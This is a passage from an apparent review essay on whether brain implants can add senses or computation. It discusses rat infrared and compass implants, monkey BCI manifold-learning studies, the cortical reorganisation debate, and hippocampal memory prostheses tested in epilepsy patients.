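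Learning a three-way choice took nearly four weeks, but much of that time was due to the experiment's design. In *Embedding a Panoramic Representation of Infrared Light* (2016), Hartmann, Thomson and colleagues fitted rats with four detectors facing in different directions, each driving its own patch of touch cortex. They report that these rats learned to locate the source in under four days, and faster still when the arrangement of detectors matched the brain's map of the whiskers. A rat could tell the source's direction by which patch was active, without having to sweep its head and compare signals. When the researchers switched which detector drove which patch in trained rats, performance dropped immediately, because the rats had learned what each patch meant and couldn't reinterpret the signals right away.

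Thomson, Zea and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function*, then moved the electrodes to visual cortex. Six rats reached 85% correct in an average of 1.3 days, compared with 3.8 days for rats with electrodes in touch cortex and about 22 for four rats from the earlier one-detector experiment. All these rats had practised with visible lamps before the surgery, and the quick learners had probably carried over what they knew about the task. When the researchers trained six new rats without that practice, three for each area, both groups needed about four days, so visual cortex may not be better suited to a new kind of light.

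The rats could also combine the new sense with an old one. In a harder version of the task, one port had both a visible and an infrared lamp on, one had only the visible lamp on, one had only the infrared lamp on, and one had neither. Only the port with both lamps on gave water. A first group of three rats struggled. For a second group, Thomson and colleagues used a larger chamber and less sensitive detectors, and those rats reached 85% in about four sessions. Lowering the maximum pulse rate from 300 a second to about 133 raised their best scores from 83% to 94%. Because small changes to the signal made such a difference, an implant that seems useless may only need better settings. In a separate test, rats with the infrared sense in touch cortex were no worse at judging the width of a gap with their whiskers, and some were better.

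### Compasses, monkeys and combining signals

Norimoto and Ikegaya (2015) gave blind rats a compass signal, as the belt does for people. They stitched the rats' eyelids shut and connected a small digital compass to electrodes in the visual cortex that fired when the rat faced north or south (Akst, *Sensing North*). The compass was similar to those in mobile phones (Discover, *Blind Rats See Again With Compass Implant*). In a T-shaped maze, blind rats without a working compass found the food about half the time, as they would by guessing, but with the compass on they quickly learned the way (Technology Networks, *Geomagnetic visual prosthesis helps blind rats find their way*).

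In a more complicated maze with several starting points, the compass rats began no better than other blind rats but soon approached the level of sighted ones. Technology Networks reports that they still did as well as sighted rats after the researchers switched the compass off. In the T-maze, switching it off had sent them back to guessing. The rats had evidently used the signal to memorize the layout of the complicated maze, and then no longer needed it. Two electrodes were enough because the only thing the rats lacked for navigation was a way to tell which way they were facing.

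Monkeys can learn a richer signal. In *A learning-based approach to artificial sensory feedback leads to optimal integration* (2014), Dadarlat and colleagues used several electrodes to tell monkeys where their hand was in relation to a target they couldn't see. *Learning to integrate sensory signals*, from the University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute, describes how the monkeys first learned to reach with visual guidance, then practised with vision and stimulation together, and finally could reach accurately with stimulation alone. They learned what the new signal meant because it changed along with something they could see, so nobody had to work out the brain's own code for hand position.

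When both signals were available, the monkeys combined them almost as well as possible. The best combination of two independent estimates gives each a weight in proportion to 1 divided by its variance, the average squared error. The combined estimate then has

variance = 1 / (1/V + 1/S)

where V is the variance of vision and S that of the stimulation. Suppose vision is typically off by 2 centimetres and the stimulation by 4, so V is 4 and S is 16. Vision should get 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate will typically be off by about 1.8 centimetres. The politician who averaged two polls of different sizes made exactly the mistake that the monkeys avoided.

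This is good news for safety, because a poor signal won't spoil a good one if the brain weights them properly. It also explains why a crude implant would do little for a healthy person. In the example, the extra signal cuts the error by only about a tenth because vision is already much better. The benefit is large only when the natural senses are poor or, as with infrared light, provide no information.

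### Do users perceive the signal or decode it?

In 2012 Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray argued that using a sensory substitution device is more like reading than like perceiving. Someone who reads the word "rain" sees ink and thinks of rain. Reading relies on a learned convention and ordinary sight, and it doesn't add a sense. On this view, a vOICe user hears a rising tone and has learned that it stands for a diagonal line. The nine seconds per letter fit this description rather well.

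Defenders can reply that the experience changes with practice. Belt wearers stop noticing the vibration and simply know where north is. Thomson and colleagues cite a study in which some people came to experience touches as visual after training on a device that turned pictures into touch. *Visuo-spatial imagery in dreams of congenitally and early blind*, a review that included 11 recent studies of such devices, concludes that both blind and sighted people can form spatial images from sound or touch, though it finds differences between this and ordinary vision.

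The reply is weaker than it looks, because fluent readers also stop noticing the shapes of letters. They can't look at a familiar word without understanding it. When a belt wearer stops feeling the buzzing, the skill has become automatic, which both sides expect.

The infrared rats don't settle the matter either. At first they scratched their faces, but later they searched the chamber, which suggests they came to treat the signal as coming from a distance. But Thomson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rats had a new kind of experience or had learned that a certain feeling in the whiskers meant water nearby. Thomson explains in *I can feel the light* that "perceive" in their paper's title includes unconscious perception. *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces* describes an experiment with other rats, which had learned to respond when their whiskers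 moved. At first they responded the same way to brain stimulation, but they soon learned to tell the two apart, so the artificial signal can't have felt much like the real one.

For someone considering an implant, how much attention the signal takes matters more than what it feels like. If every result has to go through the slow, one-at-a-time process that Zheng and Meister describe, taking in a thousand values from an implant would be like reading a thousand words on a page. If the brain handles the values automatically, as it does with colours, the user could notice the one that matters without going through the rest.

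Experimenters can measure this without asking anybody what it is like. They could have trained users do mental arithmetic at the same time and see whether their performance with the device collapses. Or they could ask users to find an odd item among 5, 10 or 20 others. A red apple takes no longer to find among 20 green ones than among 5, whereas a misspelled word takes longer to find on a fuller page. (The vOICe would do badly on this test for an uninteresting reason, since it plays its pictures over time. A device that delivers everything at once, such as a skin display, would be fairer.)

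### From new input to added computing

Adult brains can learn to use new kinds of signals without losing the old ones. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* notes that most artificial sensation in animals takes gradual training. Training time depends on the design, from about a day for a rat that already knows the task to many months for a person learning to see with sound. The resolution is usually low. These findings are fairly strong support for the claim that a mind could learn to use signals from a device, at least when the signals are simple.

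However, an infrared detector adds information but very little computing. It sends the rat a measurement, and the rat does all the thinking. A device that adds computing would take information that a mind already has, or could easily get, and compute something from it that the mind couldn't work out for itself.

*Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system* comes closer to this. Landmarks in a maze marked the correct turns, and each rat wore a small camera on its head. When a computer recognised a landmark, it stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, part of the brain's reward system, to indicate the right direction. Rats with the computer learned the maze in two trials instead of five. The computer contributed by recognising the landmarks, but the rats did about as well with a mask over their eyes and whiskers, so they hardly needed to understand the maze. The rat and computer together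 solved it faster than a rat alone, much as a driver with satellite navigation reaches a strange address faster, but this is no evidence that the rat's own thinking improved.

In some cases, it is still reasonable to extend these findings from new input to added computing. A neuron responds to a train of pulses in the same way whether an infrared detector or a chess program produced it. If a rat can learn that fast pulses mean "infrared light ahead", a chess player could presumably learn that they mean "this square is dangerous". The difficulty is getting the feedback the brain needs to learn what the pulses mean. The rat's signal changed the moment it turned its head, and it got water within a second or two if it had gone the right way. A chess player might not find out whether a warning about a square was right until ten moves later, or might never find out if they heeded it. Engineers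 could speed up the learning by training the player on thousands of positions, just as the monkeys practised with vision and stimulation together, but only where someone already knows the answers.

Another gap is the number of signals. The infrared rats received one to four values at a time, and the compass rats and belt wearers received one. Cochlear implants and PRIMA deliver more, but into pathways that already process that kind of signal. Nearly all the new senses also concerned where something was, and Hartmann's rats learned fastest when the layout of the signal matched a map already in the brain. The strongest argument for direct integration involved thousands of values with no spatial layout, such as the internal activity of an artificial network. These experiments don't suggest that an adult brain couldn't learn such a signal, but they are far from showing that it could.

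They also don't show that sending a signal directly to the cortex works better than sending it through the senses. Thomson's 2013 experiment had no group of rats in which the infrared detector drove a vibrator against the whiskers, so it doesn't show what the surgery added. A test of added computing could use the same chamber and electrodes. The lamps would all give visible light and would turn on in an order set by a rule too complicated for a rat to learn, while a small computer predicted the next one. Some rats would get the prediction through the cortex and others through a buzz on the whiskers. Because the rats would already have seen everything the computer used, any improvement over untreated rats would come from the computing, and any difference between the two groups would come from the route.

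## How far can a brain reorganise itself around an attachment?

Some neuroscientists come close to the view that any patch of cortex could learn any function. If that were true, it would hardly matter where a surgeon connected a chip. Marina Bedny argued in 2017 that areas of the human cortex are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on a broad range of unrelated functions. An adult brain that kept some of this flexibility might reorganise part of itself to suit an attachment.

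The most striking support comes from ferrets. Signals from the eyes normally pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on ferrets on the first day of life and diverted nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus that serves hearing. The auditory cortex, which they left intact, now received signals from the eye. Once the ferrets were grown, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found patches of auditory cortex that responded to lines at particular angles, as patches of visual cortex do. The connections within the auditory cortex had also come to resemble those of visual cortex.

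The ferrets could use these signals. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. Even after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on that side, the ferrets recognised lights as lights. They became much worse at detecting lights on the affected side when the researchers also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

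The surgery took place at birth, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input from the start. The experiments therefore can't show what an adult's auditory cortex would do with the same signals. Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the experiments don't show true reorganisation even in newborns. They count a region as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a new computation on it, and affects behaviour by doing so. The surgeons supplied the new input, and the response to angles looks like a new computation. But the ferrets only had to notice a light, and auditory cortex is already good at noticing signals. Sur's group had also suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense they serve. Makin and Krakauer leave open whether the rerouting would have worked in prefrontal cortex, which is built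 differently.

An implant would pass the first of these tests by design, since it delivers a new input. It could also do the new computation on its own chip. The rest of the brain would still have to read the result and act on it, and its ability to do that could depend a great deal on where the chip is connected.

### New functions or old abilities?

Makin and Krakauer argue that in the classic cases of reorganisation, the brain strengthens abilities it already had. For example, blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment, magnetic pulses that disrupted this area doubled their reading errors. This could mean that the visual cortex had begun to process touch. But pulses to the same area also impair blind people's understanding of words, and their effects spread to other parts of the brain, so the errors may have had little to do with touch. Sighted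 people who learn Braille also activate a supposedly visual area for written words when they read with their fingers. Another area responds to the sight of bodies, and in blind people it responds to body shapes that a sensory substitution device converts into sound. On this reading, the area has always processed information about bodies, and only the sense providing that information has changed.

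Deaf cats show the same pattern. Cats that are deaf from birth are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled an auditory area that normally locates sounds, which temporarily switched it off, the deaf cats lost this advantage. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no such effect. The area that helped was still locating things, but with information from the eyes.

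Some apparent reorganisation may come from how researchers map the brain. The touch cortex has a region for each finger, and after a monkey loses a finger, the regions for the neighbouring fingers seem to take over the vacant one. Most of the change appears as soon as the nerve is cut, so it probably comes from connections that were already there. In people, researchers numbed the index finger and mapped the other four by assigning each point of cortex to whichever finger activated it most. The thumb and middle finger appeared to have invaded the index finger's region. But the researchers got the same map from scans taken before the injection when they left the index finger out of the comparison. Because this method assigns every point to one of the remaining fingers, leaving a finger out makes its neighbours' regions look larger even if the brain hasn't changed.

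### The case for reorganisation

Defenders of reorganisation point to larger changes. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training*, which favours their view, describes monkeys that had lost all sensation from one arm. The entire cortical region for the arm came to respond to touch on the face, a change spanning 10 to 14 millimetres. Researchers had previously thought such changes could extend only about 2 millimetres, roughly as far as existing branches of neurons might reach.

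Makin and Krakauer accept that the region responded to the face, but they trace the signals to the brainstem, below the cortex. Silencing the brainstem relay for the hand stopped the responses, while silencing the face's own region of cortex did not, so the cortex had not needed new long-distance connections. It is fair to reply that the brain as a whole had still changed, and that someone with an implant would hardly care at which level. But the original function also seems to survive. One man who had lost his arm more than 30 years earlier still had a separate patch of cortex for each missing finger, and each patch became active when he tried to move that finger.

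A real takeover should have consequences. Herta Flor and her colleagues found that amputees with more takeover also had more phantom pain, pain that seems to come from the missing limb. *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses* calls their evidence considerable, but adds that a systematic review judged the support from brain imaging to be limited. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found that phantom pain did not depend on remapping.

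Surgery on patients with paralysed hands offers a case closer to an attachment. Surgeons moved a tendon from the arm to the hand, so a muscle that used to bend the elbow now produced a grip. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports that the muscle's place in the motor cortex shifted towards the hand area during the months patients spent learning the new movement. The study had few patients and presents the result only as an indication. The result also fits Makin and Krakauer's view, provided the hand area already had some weak influence over the muscle.

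Adults' ability to recover and learn is not in dispute. Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014), in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*, recall that for most of the twentieth century almost all neuroscientists thought the mature nervous system was fixed and substantial recovery long after an injury was impossible. Both beliefs were wrong. But recovery doesn't require a larger cortical map. After small strokes in the motor cortex, monkeys given intensive training regained their dexterity while the area for the hand expanded. Untrained monkeys also recovered, though more slowly, and their hand area shrank.

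Makin and Krakauer make the stronger case about primary sensory areas, though their definition of reorganisation is so strict that it excludes changes that would be very useful to a patient. Their account also fits the results from the infrared rats, because touch cortex already registers how strong a stimulus is and where it comes from. It gives less support to tsvibt's idea of sending prefrontal signals to visual cortex, which would have to find patterns in signals that aren't laid out like a picture.

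### Two neurons that always fire together

Brain-computer interfaces allow a more direct test, because the experimenter decides what the brain has to learn. A decoder is a program that translates recorded neural activity into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. *Emerging ideas and tools to study the emergent properties* points out that the recorded neurons are the decoder's only input, so researchers know exactly which activity produces which movement. They can then change how the decoder translates that activity and watch the animal adapt.

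Suppose a decoder reads just two neurons, A and B, whose firing rates are always equal and range from 0 to 20 spikes a second. If we plot A's rate against B's, every point that occurs lies on the diagonal. That diagonal is the neurons' intrinsic manifold, the set of activity patterns they naturally produce. The many other points on the graph, such as A at 20 and B at 0, represent patterns the neurons never produce.

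Suppose a monkey controls a cursor with two neurons whose firing rates, A and B, have always been equal. The decoder moves the cursor right at a speed of A + B − 20, so the cursor moves right at speed 20 when both neurons fire at 20, and left at the same speed when both are silent. If the experimenter reverses the rule to 20 − A − B, the monkey can still reach every target by using its slow firing pattern where it used to use its fast one, and vice versa. But if the new rule is A − B, the cursor won't move unless the monkey makes one neuron fire faster than the other, which it has never done.

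Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, recorded from between 85 and 91 electrodes in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. The monkeys steered a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. A decoder first summarised the activity on all the electrodes as the strengths of ten patterns in how the neurons tended to rise and fall together. It then converted those strengths into the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. The ten patterns defined the intrinsic manifold, so the activity occupied a ten-dimensional part of a space with about 90 dimensions.

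Each day, the monkey started with a decoder it could use easily. After 250 or 400 attempts, the researchers switched to a new one without warning. For a mapping inside the manifold, they changed how the ten patterns moved the cursor. For a mapping outside it, they changed how each electrode contributed to the patterns, so good control required neurons to fire in unfamiliar combinations. The monkey then had 400 or 600 attempts to adapt.

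Sadtler and colleagues analysed 42 sessions with mappings inside the manifold and 54 with mappings outside it. The monkeys regained good control of the cursor with the inside mappings but remained poor with the outside ones. After practising with an inside mapping, they were briefly worse at using the original decoder when it returned, just as people who have adapted to new glasses stumble when they take them off. Practice with an outside mapping produced no such after-effect, which suggests that the monkeys had learned little or nothing from it.

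Sadtler and colleagues chose the inside and outside mappings so that both kinds disrupted performance equally at first, lay equally far from the original mapping, and required similar changes in the behaviour of individual neurons. The two kinds differed in whether the monkeys could control them using patterns of neural activity they already had.

The monkeys seem to have adapted by reusing existing patterns of neural activity, which the Simons Foundation's *Neural 'Recycling' Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) calls recycling. After adapting, a monkey that wanted to move the cursor in one direction produced much the same activity it had previously produced for another. This is quick because the network doesn't have to change much. For example, two neurons might always fire together because both receive signals from a third. Getting them to fire separately would mean weakening some of those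 connections or adding others. In simulations, learning patterns outside the manifold takes much larger changes to the synapses.

*Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the possibility that activity might also look simple because the task is simple, and steering a dot to eight targets doesn't call for much variety. But if the task were the only reason the monkeys produced so few patterns, they should have produced others once those would have earned a reward. The number ten is less certain, because estimates ranged from 4 to 16 on different days, and Sadtler and colleagues say the true figure probably depends on what the animal is doing and perhaps on its skill.

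### What more practice can change

The manifold isn't a permanent limit. Sadtler and colleagues expected that mappings outside it might become learnable with several days of practice, as when someone acquires a new skill instead of adjusting an old one. Later experiments confirmed this. Over several days, monkeys began to produce patterns that researchers had not seen in those neurons before, and the new patterns helped them control the cursor. So a person who couldn't use an implant on the first day might be able to use it a week later.

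The order of the patterns is also hard to change. As a monkey moves the cursor from one target to another, its neural activity passes through a series of patterns. A team led by Aaron Batista and Byron Yu asked monkeys to produce such a series backwards. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the monkeys couldn't do it, even when they were offered a reward and a display showed them how to alter their activity. They could already produce every pattern in the series. The University of Pittsburgh's *Neural population activity is a one way highway* describes the activity as constrained to follow specific sequences.

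In *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) interprets the result as showing that these sequences can't change rapidly. Since several days of practice can produce new patterns, perhaps enough practice could also produce a new order. Even so, an implant that works in real time would have to account for the order in which the brain produces patterns. If the user's brain only goes from pattern 1 to pattern 3, a device that requires 3 followed by 1 might not respond for a long time.

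All these experiments recorded from the motor cortex of a few monkeys, and thinking may be more flexible than steering a cursor. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that the same limits apply to thought. New combinations of familiar ideas would then come from inside a manifold, and entirely new ideas from outside it. If so, the imaginary calculator implant should be easiest to use if it recognises the activity that already occurs when its owner thinks of 47 and 86. Learning to produce a separate code for digits, used only by the implant, could take far longer.

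### Does an attachment take anything away?

Someone wearing a robotic thumb could control it by pressing with their toes, but they also need their toes for balance, and a stumble might close the thumb. Dominijanni and colleagues called this the neural resource allocation problem in a 2021 paper on extra robotic limbs. The brain of someone born with a working sixth finger has developed along with the finger, but an adult who adds a limb has to control it with a nervous system that already has uses for all its parts.

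Makin and Krakauer make a similar distinction between restoration and enhancement. A device that replaces a lost ability can use the pathways that once served that ability, which seem to last for decades. If the device adds a new ability instead, it has to share pathways with existing abilities. They therefore expect enhancement to be more limited than many people have hoped, and to require extensive training.

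An attachment can share neurons with an existing ability without harming it. The infrared rats could still use their whiskers, although most of the neurons that responded to the new signal also responded to touch. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) tested whether two uses of the same neurons interfere with each other. When monkeys learned a second decoder and then returned to the first, their neural activity had changed in a way that suited the second, but they used the first just as well as before. Losey and colleagues compare this to a skier who learns to snowboard and then returns to skiing with some trace of snowboarding left in the brain. With about 90 electrodes and only two directions of movement, many patterns of activity produce the same cursor movement, so the brain can store something new without disturbing the old skill.

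Using two abilities one after the other is easier than using them together. In Sadtler's experiment, the monkeys' arms were loosely restrained and their hands hardly moved while they steered the cursor, so neurons that normally help to move the arm were available to control the cursor instead. The experiment can't show whether a monkey could steer the cursor and reach for a grape at the same time. That would be a better test of enhancement, since a healthy person wouldn't want to stop using an arm to use an implant. For an implant that helps with reasoning, the equivalent test would be whether its owner can follow a conversation while giving it commands.

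The size of a region on a brain map is a poor guide to what someone has gained or lost. If the fingers next to an amputated one gained extra computing resources, they should become more sensitive, but studies in people have found no such improvement. Blind people often have a finer sense of touch than sighted people, but extra cortex may not be the reason, because in one experiment the difference disappeared after up to four days of practice. Researchers who want to know whether an implant has displaced anything should therefore test what its owner can do with the device on and off, instead of relying on scans.

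### Fitting the device to the brain

Sadtler's monkeys could control a cursor only because the researchers had first fitted the decoder to each animal. Every morning they recorded the monkey's neural activity, found its natural patterns and built that day's decoder around them. One monkey's signals changed too much overnight for the previous day's decoder to be a useful starting point. An implant for everyday use would need to make similar adjustments automatically, or its owner would have to keep relearning it.

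The same approach applies to signals going into the brain. Makin and Krakauer's account suggests sending each result to an area that already handles similar information. For example, a warning about a location could go to an area that locates things. The device would have to translate the warning into a form that area can use.

A device fitted to existing patterns can receive only the commands that those patterns can express. tsvibt hoped that someone might adjust dozens of parameters of a computation by thought. If the activity on 90 electrodes amounts to about ten independent signals, the user could set at most about ten parameters independently, and adding electrodes among the same neurons might not help much. Other brain areas or richer tasks may well provide more independent signals.

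A device could also start with easy mappings inside the user's manifold, so that it works on the first day, and then reward slightly unfamiliar patterns over the following weeks. But if the device and the brain both keep changing, each has to adapt to something that behaves differently from the day before. Co-trained devices such as Rao's co-processor have this problem from the start. A simple precaution would be to keep the mapping fixed for several days after each change, since the monkeys needed about that long to produce new patterns.

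## Have implants that compute in the loop improved memory or thought?

The best-known implants that read from the human brain carry out the user's intentions. Some move a cursor, like the one Sadtler's monkeys used. Others decode speech from the brain activity that occurs when people try to speak, and some people who have lost their voices can now use them to hold conversations at tens of words a minute. This is a very valuable use for an implant, but it isn't evidence of better thinking. The speaker has already chosen the words before the implant decodes them, so even a perfect decoder wouldn't improve the speaker's ideas.

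Memory implants act earlier, while the brain is still storing information or making a decision. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* points out that sensory and motor prostheses connect the brain to the outside world, whereas a cortical prosthesis connects one part of the brain to another. It converts signals from one group of neurons into signals for the next, as the imaginary calculator implant would.

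### Predicting what the next neurons should do

When a person commits something to memory, an area of the hippocampus called CA3 sends signals to another area, CA1, which passes the result on to other parts of the brain. A team from Wake Forest and the University of Southern California, including Robert Hampson, Dong Song, Theodore Berger and Sam Deadwyler, built a device that computes what CA1 should do next.

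The researchers record spikes in CA3 and CA1 while someone does a memory task. They then fit a model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's, concentrating on the trials the person got right. In a later session, the computer feeds live spikes from CA3 into the model and stimulates CA1 with the pattern the model predicts.

The team calls this a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model because it uses the spikes of many neurons to predict the spikes of many others. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, the model adds up the effects of the incoming spikes, the after-effects of each output neuron's own last spike, and some random noise, then predicts a new spike when the total crosses a threshold. Because the model is nonlinear, it can also learn the effects of combinations of spikes. For example, if a neuron in CA1 fires when two particular neurons in CA3 fire together, but not when either fires alone,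 the device would trigger a pulse only when it detected both CA3 neurons firing together.

The simplest test was in rats. Researchers chemically damaged the connection between CA3 and CA1, so the device had a lost function to replace, and then tested the rats on a memory task. *Memory Prosthesis* reports that the injured rats succeeded more than 90% of the time with the device and less than 50% without it. The device added computation that the damaged brain could no longer do, but that a healthy rat's brain already does.

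### Patients who already had electrodes

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. These patients spend days in hospital with the electrodes in place, and some volunteer for memory experiments.

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported the first human test of the device. Eight patients took part, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). They saw an image, waited in front of a blank screen, and then picked the image out from four or five others. They did 37% better when the device stimulated CA1 as they first saw the image. In a second test, they had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes after seeing them, and did 35% better with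 stimulation. If these are relative improvements, as in the team's later papers, someone who recognised 60 photographs out of 100 without stimulation would recognise about 81 with it.

*Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) addresses whether any current in the hippocampus would have helped. The study included 24 patients from the same pool, 13 of whom received stimulation from the live model. On some trials the pulses followed the model's prediction, on others they came in a random pattern, and on the rest there were none. The table shows how often patients later recognised the image, grouped by their scores on memory tests before surgery.

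| Patients with results for the live model | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with impaired memory | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| 6 with normal memory | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |

The random pulses made memory worse, if anything, so the pattern of the pulses seems to matter. With the model's help, the patients with impaired memory did nearly as well as the others did unaided. The second row is more relevant to enhancement, because those patients started with normal memory and still improved. But there were only six of them, they all had epilepsy, and Roeder and colleagues sorted the patients into groups after the experiment. One of the six, a 31-year-old woman listed as Wake20, may not have had normal memory, because she appears in the team's next paper with a mild memory impairment.

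*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the similarly titled 2018 paper, tested whether a device could do without the live calculation. The team worked out fixed patterns of pulses for each patient, one for each of five categories: animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles. When a patient saw a picture of a dog, the device played that patient's "animal" pattern. If this worked, it would suggest that engineers can write a particular kind of content into a memory.

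The matching pattern mostly didn't improve memory. The 14 patients provided 67 combinations of patient and category with enough trials to analyse. Memory was significantly better with the matching pattern in nine of these and significantly worse in five. With all categories combined, three patients improved and four got worse. Each patient saw only six or seven images per category with the matching pattern, so the experiment had a statistical power of about 10%, meaning it would have missed a real effect about nine times out of ten.

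Even so, 14 significant results are more than the three or so that chance alone would produce in 67 comparisons at a 5% threshold. But when the researchers deliberately used the wrong pattern, such as "building" for a picture of a plant, they found 16 significant changes, seven for the better and nine for the worse. The stimulation evidently affected memory, but there is little sign that it conveyed specific categories such as "animal" or "plant". Roeder and colleagues conclude that the patterns were less specific than they had intended.

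The same result casts doubt on part of the 2022 paper, which reported gains of 13% to 19% from these fixed patterns. At least 12 of the 14 patients seem to have been in both studies. The earlier analysis left out the pictures of buildings, on the grounds that the category was badly designed and that stimulation always reduced performance on it. The category may well have been badly designed, since it included bridges and football stadiums as well as houses, but leaving out trials on which a treatment did harm makes the treatment look better than it is. The results in the table are more reliable, because the live model did not use categories.

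The evidence is better for the version of the device that computes in real time, but that version imitates what the patient's own hippocampus does when it works well.

### Monkeys that did better than normal

The same team had already tried a similar device in the prefrontal cortex, where it might affect decisions as well as memories. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Scientists Use Prosthetic Device to Restore and Improve Impaired Decision-Making Ability* (2012) describes five monkeys that learned to remember an image for up to two minutes and then pick it from two to eight images. They trained until they were right 70% to 75% of the time.

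The cortex is arranged in layers, and the experimenters recorded from an upper layer (2/3) and a lower one (5) at the same time. The MIMO model learned how firing in the upper layer led to firing in the lower layer when a monkey chose correctly. The experimenters then gave the monkeys cocaine, which reduced their performance by 13%. When the device detected that a monkey was about to choose wrongly, it stimulated the lower layer with the pattern for a correct choice. Performance rose to 10% above normal, even though the drug was still active. *Facilitation and restoration of cognitive function in primate prefrontal cortex* (2012) reports that stimulation also improved performance in monkeys that had not received the drug.

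This is the clearest case of a computing implant that took healthy animals past their normal level, but it doesn't show that the monkeys could think in ways they couldn't before. A monkey that is right 72% of the time produces good patterns of activity on most trials and poor ones on the rest, and its normal level is the average over all of them. A device that replaces some poor patterns with good ones raises that average without producing a better pattern than the monkey's own best.

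That kind of improvement could still be valuable. In the card game, too, healthy people reasoned worse on some occasions than on others for no apparent reason, and a device that made every attempt as good as the best ones would be a real enhancement. But the improvement would approach a limit as the person's lapses disappeared, because a copy of someone's successful brain activity won't help with a problem they have never solved.

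The gain may also be specific to the task. In 2013 the team reported a similar gain from stimulating the hippocampus in monkeys, and Discover's *augmenting memory with a neuroprosthesis* discussed how a relatively simple algorithm could outperform the hippocampus. One possible explanation it gave is that matching images on a screen is artificial and repetitive, unlike anything the hippocampus evolved to do. A monkey in the wild doesn't face the same kind of choice hundreds of times in a row, and a model fitted to one such choice might not help with a different problem. None of these experiments tested whether the gain carried over to another task.

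### Stimulating only when memory is about to fail

A second group, led by Michael Kahana at the University of Pennsylvania, built a device that tries to detect when a person is about to fail to remember something. It then delivers a short burst of current to try to prevent the lapse, rather than imitating the brain's signals.

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, worked with 25 epilepsy patients. The patients saw lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many words as they could. For at least three sessions, the researchers only recorded the brain's electrical activity. They measured its strength at frequencies from 3 to 180 cycles a second and used these measurements to train a classifier for each patient to tell the words they later remembered from the ones they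 forgot.

In later sessions, the classifier estimated the chance that the patient would recall each word. If the chance was below 50%, as it was for about half the words, the device delivered half a second of stimulation. On other lists, the classifier made its estimates but the device did not stimulate, so the researchers could compare stimulated words with unstimulated words that had looked just as likely to be forgotten.

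Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, at the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. These patients had remembered about 26% of words in the recording sessions, so the improvement would bring them to roughly 30%, or half a word more on a list of 12 if every word benefited. The result was only just statistically significant. In patients with electrodes elsewhere, recall fell slightly, but that could easily have been chance.

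When a patient later remembered one word and forgot another, the classifier gave the remembered word the higher score only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A good deal of the current therefore went to words the patient would have remembered anyway. A better classifier might produce a larger gain, but nobody knows how accurate one could be, because some forgetting presumably depends on what happens after the word disappears.

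This device adds very little to the content of anyone's thinking. Its computer does a lot of computation to determine whether to stimulate, but the brain receives the same burst whether the word is "horse" or "ladder", so the device adds at most one bit per word. The brain still does all the remembering, and the device only stimulates it at a suitable moment.

A fair test of direct integration would keep the classifier and change how it intervenes. Instead of delivering current, the computer could show the word again whenever the patient seemed likely to forget it. If a second look improved recall as much as the stimulation did, the benefit would come from good timing, and there would be no reason to send anything into the brain. (The classifier would still need a recording of brain activity, of course, but that might eventually come from outside the skull.)

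### Does the timing matter, or the place?

Stimulation without a closed loop can impair memory. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), Jacobs and colleagues stimulated patients 50 times a second while they were learning, regardless of their brain activity. The patients became worse at remembering both places and words. An earlier study had found that stimulating the entorhinal region, the main gateway to the hippocampus, improved spatial memory.

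The two experiments also stimulated different parts of the brain, so they don't establish that closed loops help and open loops hurt. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists several studies in which stimulating the hippocampus impaired memory and several in which stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres leading out of it, improved memory. The form of the current may matter too. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* (2017), Titiz, Hill and colleagues used much finer electrodes to deliver weak bursts of current to the entorhinal area, and 13 patients got better at recognising people. Roeder and colleagues suspect that their device helped partly because it never sent more than 20 pulses a second to any site.

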